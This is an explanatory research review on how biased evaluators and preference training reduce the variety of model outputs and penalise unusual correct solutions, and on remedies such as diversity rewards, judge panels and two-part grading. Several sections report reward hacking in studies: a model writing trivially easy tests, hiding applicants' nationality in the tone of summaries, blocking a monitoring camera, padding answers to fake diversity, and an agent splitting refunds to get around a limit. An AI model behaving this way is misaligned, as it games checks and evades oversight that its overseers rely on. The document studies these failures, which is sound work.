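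The distance penalty prevents this but introduces a different distortion, because the starting model's tendencies carry over. With β = 1, the odds of A over B after training are the starting model's odds multiplied by the odds that people choose A. If the starting model gives A 99% of the time and people prefer B by 70 to 30, the trained model's odds are 99 × 30/70, or about 42 to 1 in favour of A. It gives B, the answer most people prefer, about 2% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form, in which a minority preference almost disappears, preference collapse.

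They measured how lopsided real starting models are by generating two random answers to each prompt and comparing their probabilities. For most prompts, the starting model gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since a longer answer can be millions of times less probable than a shorter one without being any stranger. If so, much of this imbalance is unrelated to how familiar a solution is.

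Preference collapse also differs from the loss that typicality bias causes. The penalty alone doesn't make an equally good rare answer rarer than it was in the starting model, but it keeps the answer rare when people would have liked to see more of it. Preference collapse is evidence that training removed good unfamiliar solutions only if the model produced them more often before training.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the distance penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many answers. The bonus is the negative logarithm of the model's own probability for its answer. They prove that, apart from terms that don't matter, only this form makes the trained model's choices match people's preferences. If people prefer B by 70 to 30, the model gives B 70% of the time.

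Training with the first version produced gibberish. OPT-1.3B, a small open model, had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard training. Almost all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and the reward model had not learned to score them low enough. The revised version gives the bonus only to answers that are reasonably probable under the starting model, and applies the old penalty to the rest. It reduced the mismatch between the trained model and the reward model by 41% for OPT-1.3B (from 1.16 to 0.68) and by 29% for Llama-2-7B (from 2.23 to 1.57).

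The revision still penalizes a sound answer in a very improbable form, because it uses the starting model's probabilities to decide which answers count as sensible. Matching preferences also copies any bias in them. In the example with α = 0.6, the rarer of the two equally good solutions would get a share of 30%, because biased raters choose it 30% of the time. That is far better than 1.5%, but fair raters would have given it 50%.

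Matching people's preferences makes sense for a model that answers questions about drinks or restaurant menus, but it doesn't make sense for an agent that repairs software. If 30% of reviewers prefer a fix that doesn't work, the agent should not write that fix 30% of the time.

### Variety before and after training

Some developers publish a copy of their model after every stage of training, so researchers can see when its answers become less varied. The first stage is usually supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and preference training comes next. The two models in the following table had their preference training done with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model on people's choices without a separate reward model.

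Zhang and colleagues asked the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 to continue each of 100 poems 30 times, and scored diversity as 100% minus the average similarity in meaning between the continuations. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave OLMo 2 a more artificial task. They asked it 200 times to answer at random with stated probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%. They measured the total variation distance between the stated probabilities and the frequencies of the model's answers, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. A model that always answers A when asked for a 70/30 split scores 0.30.

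| Stage | Tulu 3, diversity of poems | OLMo 2, distance from the requested split |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 20.8% | 0.321 |
| After preference training | 10.8% | 0.411 |

Both models narrowed at both stages, but supervised fine-tuning accounts for about 70% of Tulu 3's total drop and about half of OLMo 2's. No evaluator scores anything at that stage, so biased scores can't have caused that part of the drop, although the people or models that supplied the example answers may have had the same preference for typical text. Jang and colleagues found the same narrowing in Mistral-7B, whose developers describe its training as supervised fine-tuning without any preference stage. Its distance rose from 0.20 in the base model to 0.45 after fine-tuning.

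Typicality bias could explain the fall in variety during preference training, but so could training that amplified small, real differences in quality, as in the example of 51% and 49%. To separate these causes, the teams would have had to train two copies of the same model, one on the original ratings and one on ratings corrected for typicality, and neither did. Some of the base model's variety was also presumably incoherent output, which is no loss.

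Preference training doesn't always narrow a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a study in which preference training reduced the diversity of summaries but didn't meaningfully affect diversity in instruction following. It also cites research finding that the training stage with the largest drop in diversity varies between model families.

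In their own experiments, published in September 2026, Skobelev and colleagues measured the probability of a collision, their term for two answers to the same prompt being the same. If 80% of answers use one solution and 20% use another, this probability is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. After the training in the first example, which shifts the shares to 98.5% and 1.5%, it is 0.97. They divide the model's collision probability by that of the people it is supposed to resemble, so a ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform and one below 1 means it is too varied.

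One of their datasets, CodeNet, consists of programs that people wrote to solve set problems, which makes it the closest of these experiments to an agent's work. Exact matches between programs are rare, so they compared the programs' structure by counting the edits needed to turn one program's syntax tree (a diagram of how its parts fit together) into another's. They tested four small models with between 2 and 4 billion parameters, all already trained to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote programs that were more alike than people's and others wrote programs that were less alike. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved the typical ratio towards 1 from both directions.

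They also proved that the gap between a model's collision probability and its target's can't exceed the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them. With a divergence of 0.01, for example, the gap is at most 0.1. A model that has learned to imitate its examples almost perfectly must therefore be about as varied as they are. Supervised fine-tuning has no built-in tendency to narrow a model. When it does narrow one, the likely reasons are that the examples are too few or too uniform. A small set of texts can be responsible. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites work that traced one open model's habit of writing about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its fine-tuning data.

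The CodeNet experiment has two limits as evidence about ingenuity. Its target was human variety, so a model that meets the target will reproduce both common and rare human methods at their usual rates. The models were also trained to imitate people's solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how training on graders' scores would have affected the variety of their programs.

### Asking for several answers at once

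A model whose answers have narrowed may have lost the ability to produce unusual ones, or it may still be able to produce them but rarely do so. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a method they call Verbalized Sampling, which requires no training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. They argue that the most probable reply to a request for one joke is the most stereotypical joke, while the most probable reply to a request for several jokes with their probabilities is a varied set.

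With this method, the diversity of Tulu 3's poems stayed around 30% after every stage of training. After preference training, that was 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% when the model was asked for one poem at a time. The method recovered a little over half of the diversity lost in training, which means training had suppressed much of the model's variety without erasing it.

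People also noticed the difference. Thirty raters for each kind of writing judged how similar pairs of outputs were, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Kind of writing | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories.

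More varied writing isn't necessarily better, and the quality scores came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model judge that may have its own biases. A mathematics experiment avoids this problem because the answers were scored against a key. Zhang and colleagues had two larger models write 1,000 competition questions, trained small models on worked solutions to them, and tested the small models on standard mathematics problems. Without this extra training, the small models averaged 32.8%. Training on questions requested one at a time lowered the average to 30.6%, while questions requested as a plain list raised it to 34.3%. Verbalized Sampling raised it to 36.1%, or 37.5% when the requests continued over several turns. The variety that helped here was in the practice questions, not in the ways of solving them.

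Jang and colleagues also found that models can describe a spread of answers that they can't produce one at a time. When they asked GPT-4o for a random choice with A at 70% and B at 30%, it chose A in all 200 attempts. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. This is weak evidence that the model retains information that its individual answers don't show, because the prompt stated the percentages. A test with real opinion surveys is more convincing, because the model had to supply the percentages itself. GPT-4o's average distance from the human results was 0.22 when it was asked for the whole distribution of replies, and 0.46 when it was asked to answer as 100 different people, one at a time.

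Forbidding a model's favourite answer can make it settle on a new one. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o picked 42 in 78% of attempts. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of attempts. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found the same pattern in character names across 44,782 stories by 20 models. Lists of banned names made the models settle on new favourites, many of them names that real people don't have. Asking for several sets of names with probabilities worked better, reducing repetition by 89% on average, and keeping a running count of the names already used brought the reduction to 95%.

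That running count points to a limit of Verbalized Sampling. Someone has to choose among the five answers, and a judge that favours familiar ones will choose the answer the model would have given anyway. Also, unlike agents' solutions, most of the poems and names are acceptable. The method recovered half of the lost variety in poems, but we can't infer from this whether a coding agent could find a correct but unusual design, or whether it would have to sort through many more wrong ones first.

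### Rewarding only the steps an overseer approves

Some safety researchers want to limit an agent to strategies that people understand, and *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method for doing so. The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score for behaviour that its designers would reject if they understood it. An agent that takes many steps can set up the deception early and collect the reward later, and a person who checks each step separately may not notice.

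In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses each step to maximise

reward for this step + expected rewards from all later steps.

Under MONA, which stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, it maximises

reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step,

where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later on. The overseer can be a person or a model. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps looked promising to the overseer in advance. It gains nothing from a step that pays off later for reasons the overseer didn't see.

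Farquhar and colleagues tried this in three small test environments. In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, and its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but better on the separate ones. In another environment, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on the loans using only its summaries. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and its decisions were about as good as they could be without that information.

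The drawback is that the agent also can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the Go program AlphaGo. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move looked like a blunder to top players, who realised only afterwards that it was brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would find it difficult or impossible to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it beforehand.

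In the pass/fail example, suppose the overseer expects the unusual route to work 40% of the time when it really works 90% of the time. Ordinary training with an accurate grader would correct this mistake, because the route would keep succeeding and earning its reward. Under MONA, the successes don't correct it. The researchers found that letting the overseer update its approval based on results brings the original problem back. When they based approval on what happened after each summary, using a fixed copy of the model to make the loan decisions, the agent learned to hide the nationality again.

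The overseer can still examine a step more carefully before judging it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using prediction markets or even whole research projects to do this. The agent could also explain its reasoning first, though a persuasive explanation may mislead the overseer. They also added random errors to the approval in the third environment, a simple grid in which an agent pushes blocks into a hole. Agents with very noisy approval could complete the task only by planning further ahead, which made them more likely to cheat by blocking the camera that monitored the hole.

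Whether MONA's discount on unfamiliar strategies is justified depends on how far the designers trust the score. In Go the rules define winning exactly, so a strange strategy that wins must be good. When the score only approximates what people want, a strange strategy with a high score may be a discovery or a hack, and people may be unable to tell which. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, because those systems can do only limited harm. They also argue that MONA loses some good strategies, but they don't measure this loss. None of the three environments contained an excellent, permitted plan that the overseer would have failed to approve.

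### The cost of solutions people can check

An earlier experiment did measure a harm, though a different one. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models from the GPT-4 family to solve school mathematics problems. When they trained a model only on whether its final answer was correct, its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and stranger. It solved each problem in several ways, and late in training its text was mostly unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

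To keep solutions readable, the researchers trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover tried to write solutions that the verifier would accept, correct ones in its helpful role and wrong ones in its sneaky role. In each round, the verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, including those from earlier rounds, and then the prover trained against it. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the helpful solutions became more accurate and easier for people to judge.

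The final model was more accurate than the starting model but less accurate than the one trained on correctness alone. The researchers call this shortfall the legibility tax. Part of it could come from the set-up, because the helpful and sneaky roles shared one set of parameters, which the researchers think may have lowered the helpful role's accuracy at the end of each round.

Some of the tax may come from how the prover was scored. In the most successful version, the prover got a score of −1 whenever the verifier found its solution less convincing than the average of its attempts at that problem, even if the solution was correct. The scoring therefore deliberately produced false rejections of correct but unconvincing solutions. The researchers chose it because putting convincingness first made training more stable, and training went worse when they tried putting correctness first.

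The verifier's size also mattered. A verifier pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well. One ten times smaller made training unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. One as large as the prover led to solutions that were accurate but also hard to follow. The results suggest that an evaluator can be too weak to check the work at all, though the researchers say better settings might have changed the outcome.

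The model lost accuracy on school mathematics, which isn't the same as losing ingenuity. An unintelligible solution that reaches the right answer may be an ordinary calculation written badly. The experiment shows that requiring solutions to be understandable can reduce the number of correct answers, but it doesn't show whether any of the lost answers came from a method worth keeping.

Kirchner and colleagues noted that separating the model's working from its proof that the answer is correct could avoid the conflict. Kim and Lee (2026) take a similar approach in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first train a solver only for correctness, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, learns to rewrite the solver's solution in a form that a weaker system can check, while keeping the same answer. The solver can use any method because it is not penalized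 for being hard to follow. But the translation has to be faithful, since a neat argument for the right answer is of little use to a reviewer who needs to know what the solver did.

This approach suits mathematics, where people want the answer. An agent's route can matter too, because the agent may have deleted files or contacted customers along the way. A translator could help explain an unusual route to the person who has to approve it, but it would have to describe the route the agent took, not a more conventional one with the same result.

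### What agents find when the result can be checked

None of these experiments measures lost ingenuity in agents. Tulu 3 lost variety in poems, OLMo 2 became worse at random choices, and the prover lost correct answers. To measure lost ingenuity, researchers would have to record an agent's attempts at the same tasks before and after training, use a reliable independent check to find the correct, permitted solutions, and group those solutions by method. The comparison of program structures on CodeNet could provide a rough grouping. Researchers could then count the methods that had become rarer. They would also need to train a second copy of the agent with a grader that accepted every valid solution, since some methods may become rarer only because the agent found better ones.

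AlphaGo's 37th move is evidence that training on scores doesn't always make a system conventional. AlphaGo was scored on winning or losing, and the rules of Go don't deduct points for moves that experts find odd. The model that OpenAI trained only for correct answers also moved away from human-written solutions, and the loan model invented a code that its designers had never suggested. Reinforcement learning can be very good at finding unfamiliar strategies when they score higher than familiar ones. In the pass/fail example, a grader that recognised every success would have given the unusual route 0.90 and the familiar one 0.60, and the agent would have adopted the unusual route.

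The loan model's code was inventive but forbidden, so inventiveness alone doesn't show that training has preserved anything valuable. An agent's successful inventions also don't show what else it would have found with a better grader. They have the same survivor bias as the famous rejected ideas that later succeeded, except that here we see the ideas the grader accepted.

Checkable results also protect the best route better than they protect variety. If two routes always succeed, they earn the same score, so an agent loses nothing by settling on one. OLMo 2's last stage of training used answers that a program could check, and the model's distance from the requested split rose again, from 0.411 to 0.442. The rise was smaller than in the earlier stages, and that training wasn't meant to teach random choice.

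The order of the training stages may matter more. An agent can learn only from attempts it makes, and both Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 went through preference training before they trained on checkable answers. If a base model uses an excellent but unusual route in 2% of its attempts, and developers sample 16 attempts at each task, the route will appear at least once for about 28% of tasks, often enough for a good grader to reward it. If preference training has already cut the route to 0.1% of attempts, it will appear for only 1.6% of tasks, and even a perfectly fair grader will seldom be able to reward it.

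## Attempts to correct evaluators and what they cost

Lowering the bar for unfamiliar work and giving the evaluator better information both reduce false rejections of such work, but lowering the bar also lets in much more bad work. In the first section's example, the evaluator has a single reading of an unfamiliar solution, with a typical error of 15 points, and the solution passes if the evaluator's best estimate is at least 60. The table compares that policy with two alternatives. With the lower bar, a solution passes if its reading is above about 66, instead of 82.5 under the original policy.

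| Policy | Solutions of quality 70 that pass | Solutions of quality 50 that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reading, original bar | 20% | 1.5% |
| One reading, lower bar | 61% | 15% |
| Three independent readings, original bar | 61% | 2% |

Few of the studies below include the bad unfamiliar solutions needed to tell these two remedies apart.

### Asking people a different question

Mueller, Wakslak and Krishnan (2014), in *Construing creativity*, tried changing how people think about an idea before they judge it. Asking how an idea would be carried out draws attention to details that haven't been worked out, while asking why anyone would want it draws attention to its purpose. In three studies, the researchers either prompted one of these ways of thinking or varied how far away the idea seemed, because people tend to think about distant things in more general terms. People thinking in general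 terms rated the same creative idea as more creative than people thinking about details did. Ratings of an uncreative idea didn't change.

The uncreative idea provides a comparison that Mueller's earlier running-shoe experiment lacked, and it makes a general rise in generosity an unlikely explanation. But people again rated creativity rather than deciding whether to back the idea. The studies also don't show how people rate a creative idea that won't work, which is where the correction would do harm. People discover that an idea is impractical by asking how it would be carried out. The reviewers of AI research ideas who assumed that the planned experiments would succeed were already thinking too little about how the ideas would be carried out, and they rated them too high.

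Johnson and Proudfoot found that people disagree more about novel ideas. In an interview with Swift, Johnson advised people presenting a new idea to help choose what the audience compares it with, as entrepreneurs do when they call a company "the Uber of pet food". He had given maple syrup to someone from a country that doesn't have it, who asked whether it was honey. Someone expecting honey will judge the syrup differently from someone who has eaten the synthetic kind. Johnson also advised treating mixed reviews as ambiguous and asking people who hate an idea what criteria they are using.

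The interview includes no test of this advice, and its two parts probably have different drawbacks. A flattering comparison helps a bad pet-food company as much as a good one, so it makes approval easier for whoever is best at choosing comparisons. It would be safer if the evaluators agreed on a comparison before hearing the pitch. Asking opponents for their criteria adds information, because an objection that depends on a particular assumption can be checked.

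Organisations can also ask evaluators to score each criterion separately. *Managers Reject Ideas Customers Want* (Harvard Business Review, 2014) describes research in which managers, executives and other people involved with a set of ideas rated each one for creativity, feasibility and profitability. Customers then rated how desirable the ideas were. They preferred the ideas that insiders had rated most creative, not those rated most feasible or profitable. A single overall score would have hidden this. However, the insiders may have been right about profit, because customers don't have to build the product and may not buy what they say they want.

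Scoring novelty and usefulness separately doesn't remove a bias in the usefulness score. Someone who doubts an idea's usefulness because the idea is new will still give it a low mark for usefulness. Adding the novelty score to the total would compensate, but it would also reward novelty for its own sake, which makes little sense for a software repair. A novelty score may be more useful for deciding which solutions deserve a second reading.

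The most informative remedy is to judge an idea after someone has tried it, although a failed trial may reflect poor execution rather than a poor idea. In a study by Si and colleagues, researchers spent about 4,400 hours carrying out 43 ideas. Most organisations could not do this for every proposal, but they could do it for those near the pass mark. A trial of an agent's code, by contrast, may take only seconds.

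### Checklists for model judges

A model judge given a vague instruction can fall back on what good work usually looks like. *Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents MADE, a system that replaces the vague instruction with a checklist. One model splits a request, such as drawing a chart, into requirements that a judge can mark yes or no, for example whether the chart has a title. Another model writes four solutions. The judge, GPT-4o, marks each requirement and explains any failures, and the writing model uses those comments to revise the better solutions. In the experiments, this process ran for up to three rounds.

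On a set of software tasks, MADE's solutions met 61.9% of the requirements, compared with 39.9% for the best of three rival systems. The best of MADE's first attempts already met 48.5%, so not all of that lead came from revising under the judge's guidance. Almost no task ever had all its requirements met, and the share of tasks with all of them met fell from 3.64% to 1.82% over the rounds. Those percentages match two tasks and one task out of 55, so the fall could easily be chance.

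Zhao and colleagues didn't run the system with an undivided instruction, so their results don't show how much the checklist contributed. They removed the judge's written comments, which lowered the average score on a chart-drawing benchmark from 59.85 to 54.30 out of 100. They also tested the judge's consistency by adding noise to the chart images or making its answers more random. Its repeated scores had a reliability of about 0.9 in both cases, where 1 is perfect, but a judge this consistent could still reject the same good solution every time.

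None of these tests included correct but uncommon solutions. The chart benchmark is particularly unsuited to judging them, because it scores a chart by its similarity to a reference image. In the example Zhao and colleagues print, the system started with scattered points and ended with a smooth heat map like the reference. That was probably an improvement, but the benchmark would also have penalised a good chart of another kind.

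A checklist can help or hurt an unfamiliar solution, depending on its items. Any correct Fibonacci function passes "Returns 55 when n is 10." But if the checklist requires the function to call itself, a judge following it would reject a solution that uses repeated squaring instead more reliably than a judge asked only whether the code is good.

Checklists can also go wrong when developers use them as a training reward. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), training a small model on checklist scores raised its repeated-phrase score from 11.51 to 13.58, and stray non-English fragments appeared in its stories. The paper's own method, which compares pairs of answers and introduces the training in stages, lowered that score to 7.52, so the damage is avoidable.

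### Panels, doubt and calibration

Anthropic's guide to evaluations lists consensus among several judges as one way to use model graders. It also recommends using a separate judge for each criterion, letting judges answer "Unknown", and calibrating them closely against human experts. The guide reports no experiments on these practices.

The effect of using a panel of judges depends on its voting rule. Suppose each of three judges wrongly rejects 20% of correct uncommon solutions and wrongly accepts 10% of incorrect ones, and their mistakes are independent.

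| Rule | Correct solutions rejected | Incorrect solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge decides | 20% | 10% |
| All three must accept | 49% | 0.1% |
| Two of three must accept | 10% | 3% |
| One acceptance is enough | 0.8% | 27% |

Requiring a majority reduces both errors, but only because the mistakes are independent. If all three judges reject the same 20% of correct solutions, every voting rule rejects them. Choosing judges from different developers may not be enough to make their mistakes independent, since the two model judges in the study of research questions came from different companies and both leaned the opposite way from the experts. Giving the judges different instructions may help, because removing one sentence from the instructions changed many of GPT-5.4's verdicts on novelty.

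Letting a judge answer "Unknown" separates solutions it thinks are wrong from solutions it can't assess. Anthropic recommends the option to stop judges making things up, but it could also help unfamiliar solutions if someone reviews the unknowns. If unknowns count as failures, a solution that might have passed on a guess now always fails. If a judge answers "Unknown" on 5% of 100,000 training attempts and a person spends five minutes reviewing each unknown, the reviews take more than 400 hours.

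Calibrating a judge against experts can hide its bias against unfamiliar solutions. Suppose developers compare a judge with experts on 1,000 solutions, of which 50 are uncommon and 25 of those are correct. A judge that is right about every common solution and rejects every uncommon one would agree with the experts 97.5% of the time. Developers would notice the bias only if they measured agreement on correct uncommon solutions separately, and they would need more than 25 examples to do that well. If the experts themselves are biased against unfamiliar methods, calibration trains the same bias into the judge.

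Nobody appears to have shown that a checklist, a panel, an "Unknown" option or calibration reduces false rejections of uncommon solutions in particular. In MADE's experiments, more requirements were met and scores were steady. Panels and calibration are mainly ways to raise agreement.

### Grading the result and checking the route

In its January 2026 guide, Anthropic generally advises developers to grade "what the agent produced, not the path it took". This removes a common cause of false rejections, but it fails when the rules forbid the path itself. A grader that checks only a company's final records can't distinguish an agent that verified a customer's identity before issuing a refund from one that refunded the same account without checking who was asking.

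The guide's example of a refund task combines both kinds of check. The ticket must be resolved and the refund processed within ten turns, and the agent must have verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and sent a confirmation. Verifying identity and staying under $100 are rules about what the agent may do, while the confirmation is part of the result the customer needs. The ten-turn limit is a preference about cost, so an agent that needs twelve turns for a difficult case hasn't done anything wrong.

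A two-part grade would record separately whether the agent achieved the result and whether each action was permitted. The attempts below are invented.

| Attempt | Result achieved? | Actions permitted? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifies identity, refunds $80, confirms | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Verifies identity, finds an accidental double charge of $80, cancels the duplicate, confirms | Yes | Yes | Pass |
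| Refunds $80 without verifying identity | Yes | No | Fail |
| Verifies identity, then sends two refunds of $80 to a customer owed $160 | Yes | Unclear | Refer to whoever wrote the rule |
| Verifies identity, then passes the $160 claim to a supervisor | Not yet | Yes | Partial credit |

The second attempt is ingenious and legitimate if the company lets agents cancel charges. It would fail the grader in the guide's example, which checks for a processed refund and a call to the refund tool. A better result check would test whether the customer got the $80 back.

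The fourth attempt shows a weakness of checking actions one at a time. Each refund is under $100, but together they may get around the limit, as the airline agent's cabin upgrade got around the ban on changing flights. If the company cares about the total, the rule has to limit the total. The grader should also read the actions from the system's log rather than the agent's own account.

With this grade, developers must still decide how to treat actions that no rule mentions. If these are allowed by default, the agent will find loopholes, but if they are forbidden, the grader will again reject anything its designers didn't foresee. Marking them "unclear" avoids both problems, but someone has to settle each case and write down the answer. The guide also advises developers to test both situations where a behaviour should occur and situations where it shouldn't. For refunds, that would mean some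 tasks where splitting a payment is fine and others where it breaks the rules, so that the agent can't do well by always or never splitting.

Anthropic's guide also recommends reading transcripts to check whether a failure was the agent's fault or the grader's. This can find false rejections of unusual solutions, but it is slow. If 2% of an agent's failures are of that kind, reading 50 randomly chosen failures has a 64% chance of finding at least one, and reaching 95% takes about 150. A quicker check in the guide is to look for tasks that a frontier model fails on every one of many attempts, since these are usually broken. This check misses a task that accepts the usual solution and rejects the unusual one, because its pass rate looks normal.

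### Paying the model to be different

Developers can also leave the evaluator as it is and reward the model for unusual answers. Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, modified direct preference optimisation, in which every pair of compared answers normally counts equally. In their version, each pair counts in proportion to

λ₁ × diversity + λ₂ × novelty + λ₃ × surprise + λ₄ × quality,

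where the scores describe the preferred answer and the λs set how much each matters. Diversity is how far the answer is in meaning from other preferred answers to the same prompt. Novelty is how much the spread of meanings among its words differs from theirs. Surprise is its perplexity under another language model, so it rewards what typicality bias penalises. Quality comes from a reward model.

This method can weaken an evaluator's bias but not reverse it. If raters choose an ordinary answer over a sound but strange one, the ordinary answer's low scores for novelty and surprise reduce how much the model learns from the pair. But the model still doesn't learn to prefer the strange answer, because only the chosen answer's scores count. The raters were at least judging creativity rather than helpfulness. However, to reduce noise, Ismayilzada and colleagues kept only answers on which every rater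 agreed. They acknowledge that this may hide real disagreement, and it may also have removed some of the most novel answers.

The trained models scored high on novelty, diversity and surprise without a large drop in quality. Most of these tests used the same formulas as the training, so they show that the models learned what the formulas reward. The version trained for surprise completed "At a sleepover we..." with "Operate on each other to implant a permanent adrenaline gland," while GPT-4o wrote about a fort of pillows and fairy lights.

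People also preferred the new models. In 320 comparisons by fifteen raters, the version trained for novelty, diversity and surprise beat the ordinary models and GPT-4o. The test was narrow because all four prompts asked for the end of a sentence, and the researchers entered only the answers from each model that scored highest on their own automatic measure. Raters chose the more creative ending, so the test couldn't show whether the models would find correct solutions to a problem.

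Ismayilzada and colleagues noticed that their models were more likely to give unsafe or toxic answers, even when the prompt didn't call for them. The cause may be the training data, which included ideas for taking revenge on people, rather than the reward for novelty. But those examples made up only about 1% of the pairs, and the researchers didn't train a model without them.

Other methods reward a model during reinforcement learning for answers that differ from its other answers to the same prompt. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. If two of four jokes about programming use the same pun, each of those two gets a diversity score of 2/3, and the others get 1. Because the scores are multiplied, an answer with a quality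 score of zero gets no reward, however different it is.

On NoveltyBench, a benchmark of answer variety, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave 5.28 distinct answers per prompt before training, 2.08 after training on quality alone, and 5.49 after training with the new method. The new method kept the variety the model already had but added little. GPT-4o also rated the resulting answers higher in quality than those of the model trained on quality alone. But the classifier used to tell answers apart during training learned from the same human examples as the benchmark's classifier, so the two probably share mistakes.

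One of their examples makes the gain look smaller. A user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and says not to explain the choice. The original 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" four times. The trained model names Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a long, unwanted justification. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because the reasons differ, but someone choosing where to shop gets only three different suggestions.

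The evidence from mathematics is stronger because a program can check the answers. Li and colleagues report that on math problems the method beat quality-only training both in first-attempt accuracy and in the chance that at least one of several attempts is right. The second improvement could come from more varied solution methods or from higher accuracy on each attempt.

Checking that answers are correct doesn't stop a model from faking diversity. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), a model rewarded for correctness and diversity learned to solve a school mathematics problem and then add random text, which made its answers look different. When text unrelated to the question earned less credit, the model switched to superficially related padding. The padding disappeared when a reward model scored the whole response. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration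 for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) suggests rewarding diversity only when the solution is correct and capping that reward. The cap limits what a model can gain by padding, but requiring a correct solution doesn't prevent padding, since the padded answers in the first paper were correct.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) sets a minimum quality score for each prompt, based on a reward model's scores for five answers from the original model. Training gives the model six numbered roles, and each role's answer earns a diversity reward only if it meets the minimum. Penalties discourage long answers and switching languages. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with about 18 before training. Its average accuracy on general tests also rose, from 62.9% to 73.2%. When the researchers rewarded diversity alone, the answers were the most varied, but accuracy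 collapsed when the model used its different roles.

Results on scientific ideas were mixed. For proposing hypotheses from data, the diversity score rose from 0.144 to 0.547 and the quality score fell from 4.03 to 3.80. For proposing a new paper based on earlier ones, diversity barely rose (0.155 to 0.176) and quality fell from 4.25 to 3.96. Some of the variety is also less impressive when the answers are read. When asked for one well-received book that often appears on best-of lists, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The trained model, answering in six roles, named that book and five others, but four of the six titles contained the word "night", and *The Night Fire*, a crime novel, is a doubtful answer to the question.

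The minimum quality requirement keeps nonsense from earning the diversity reward, but it also brings back the original problem. If the reward model scores a sound but uncommon solution too low, that solution misses the minimum and earns no diversity reward. The model being trained then becomes more varied only within the range the biased evaluator already accepts.
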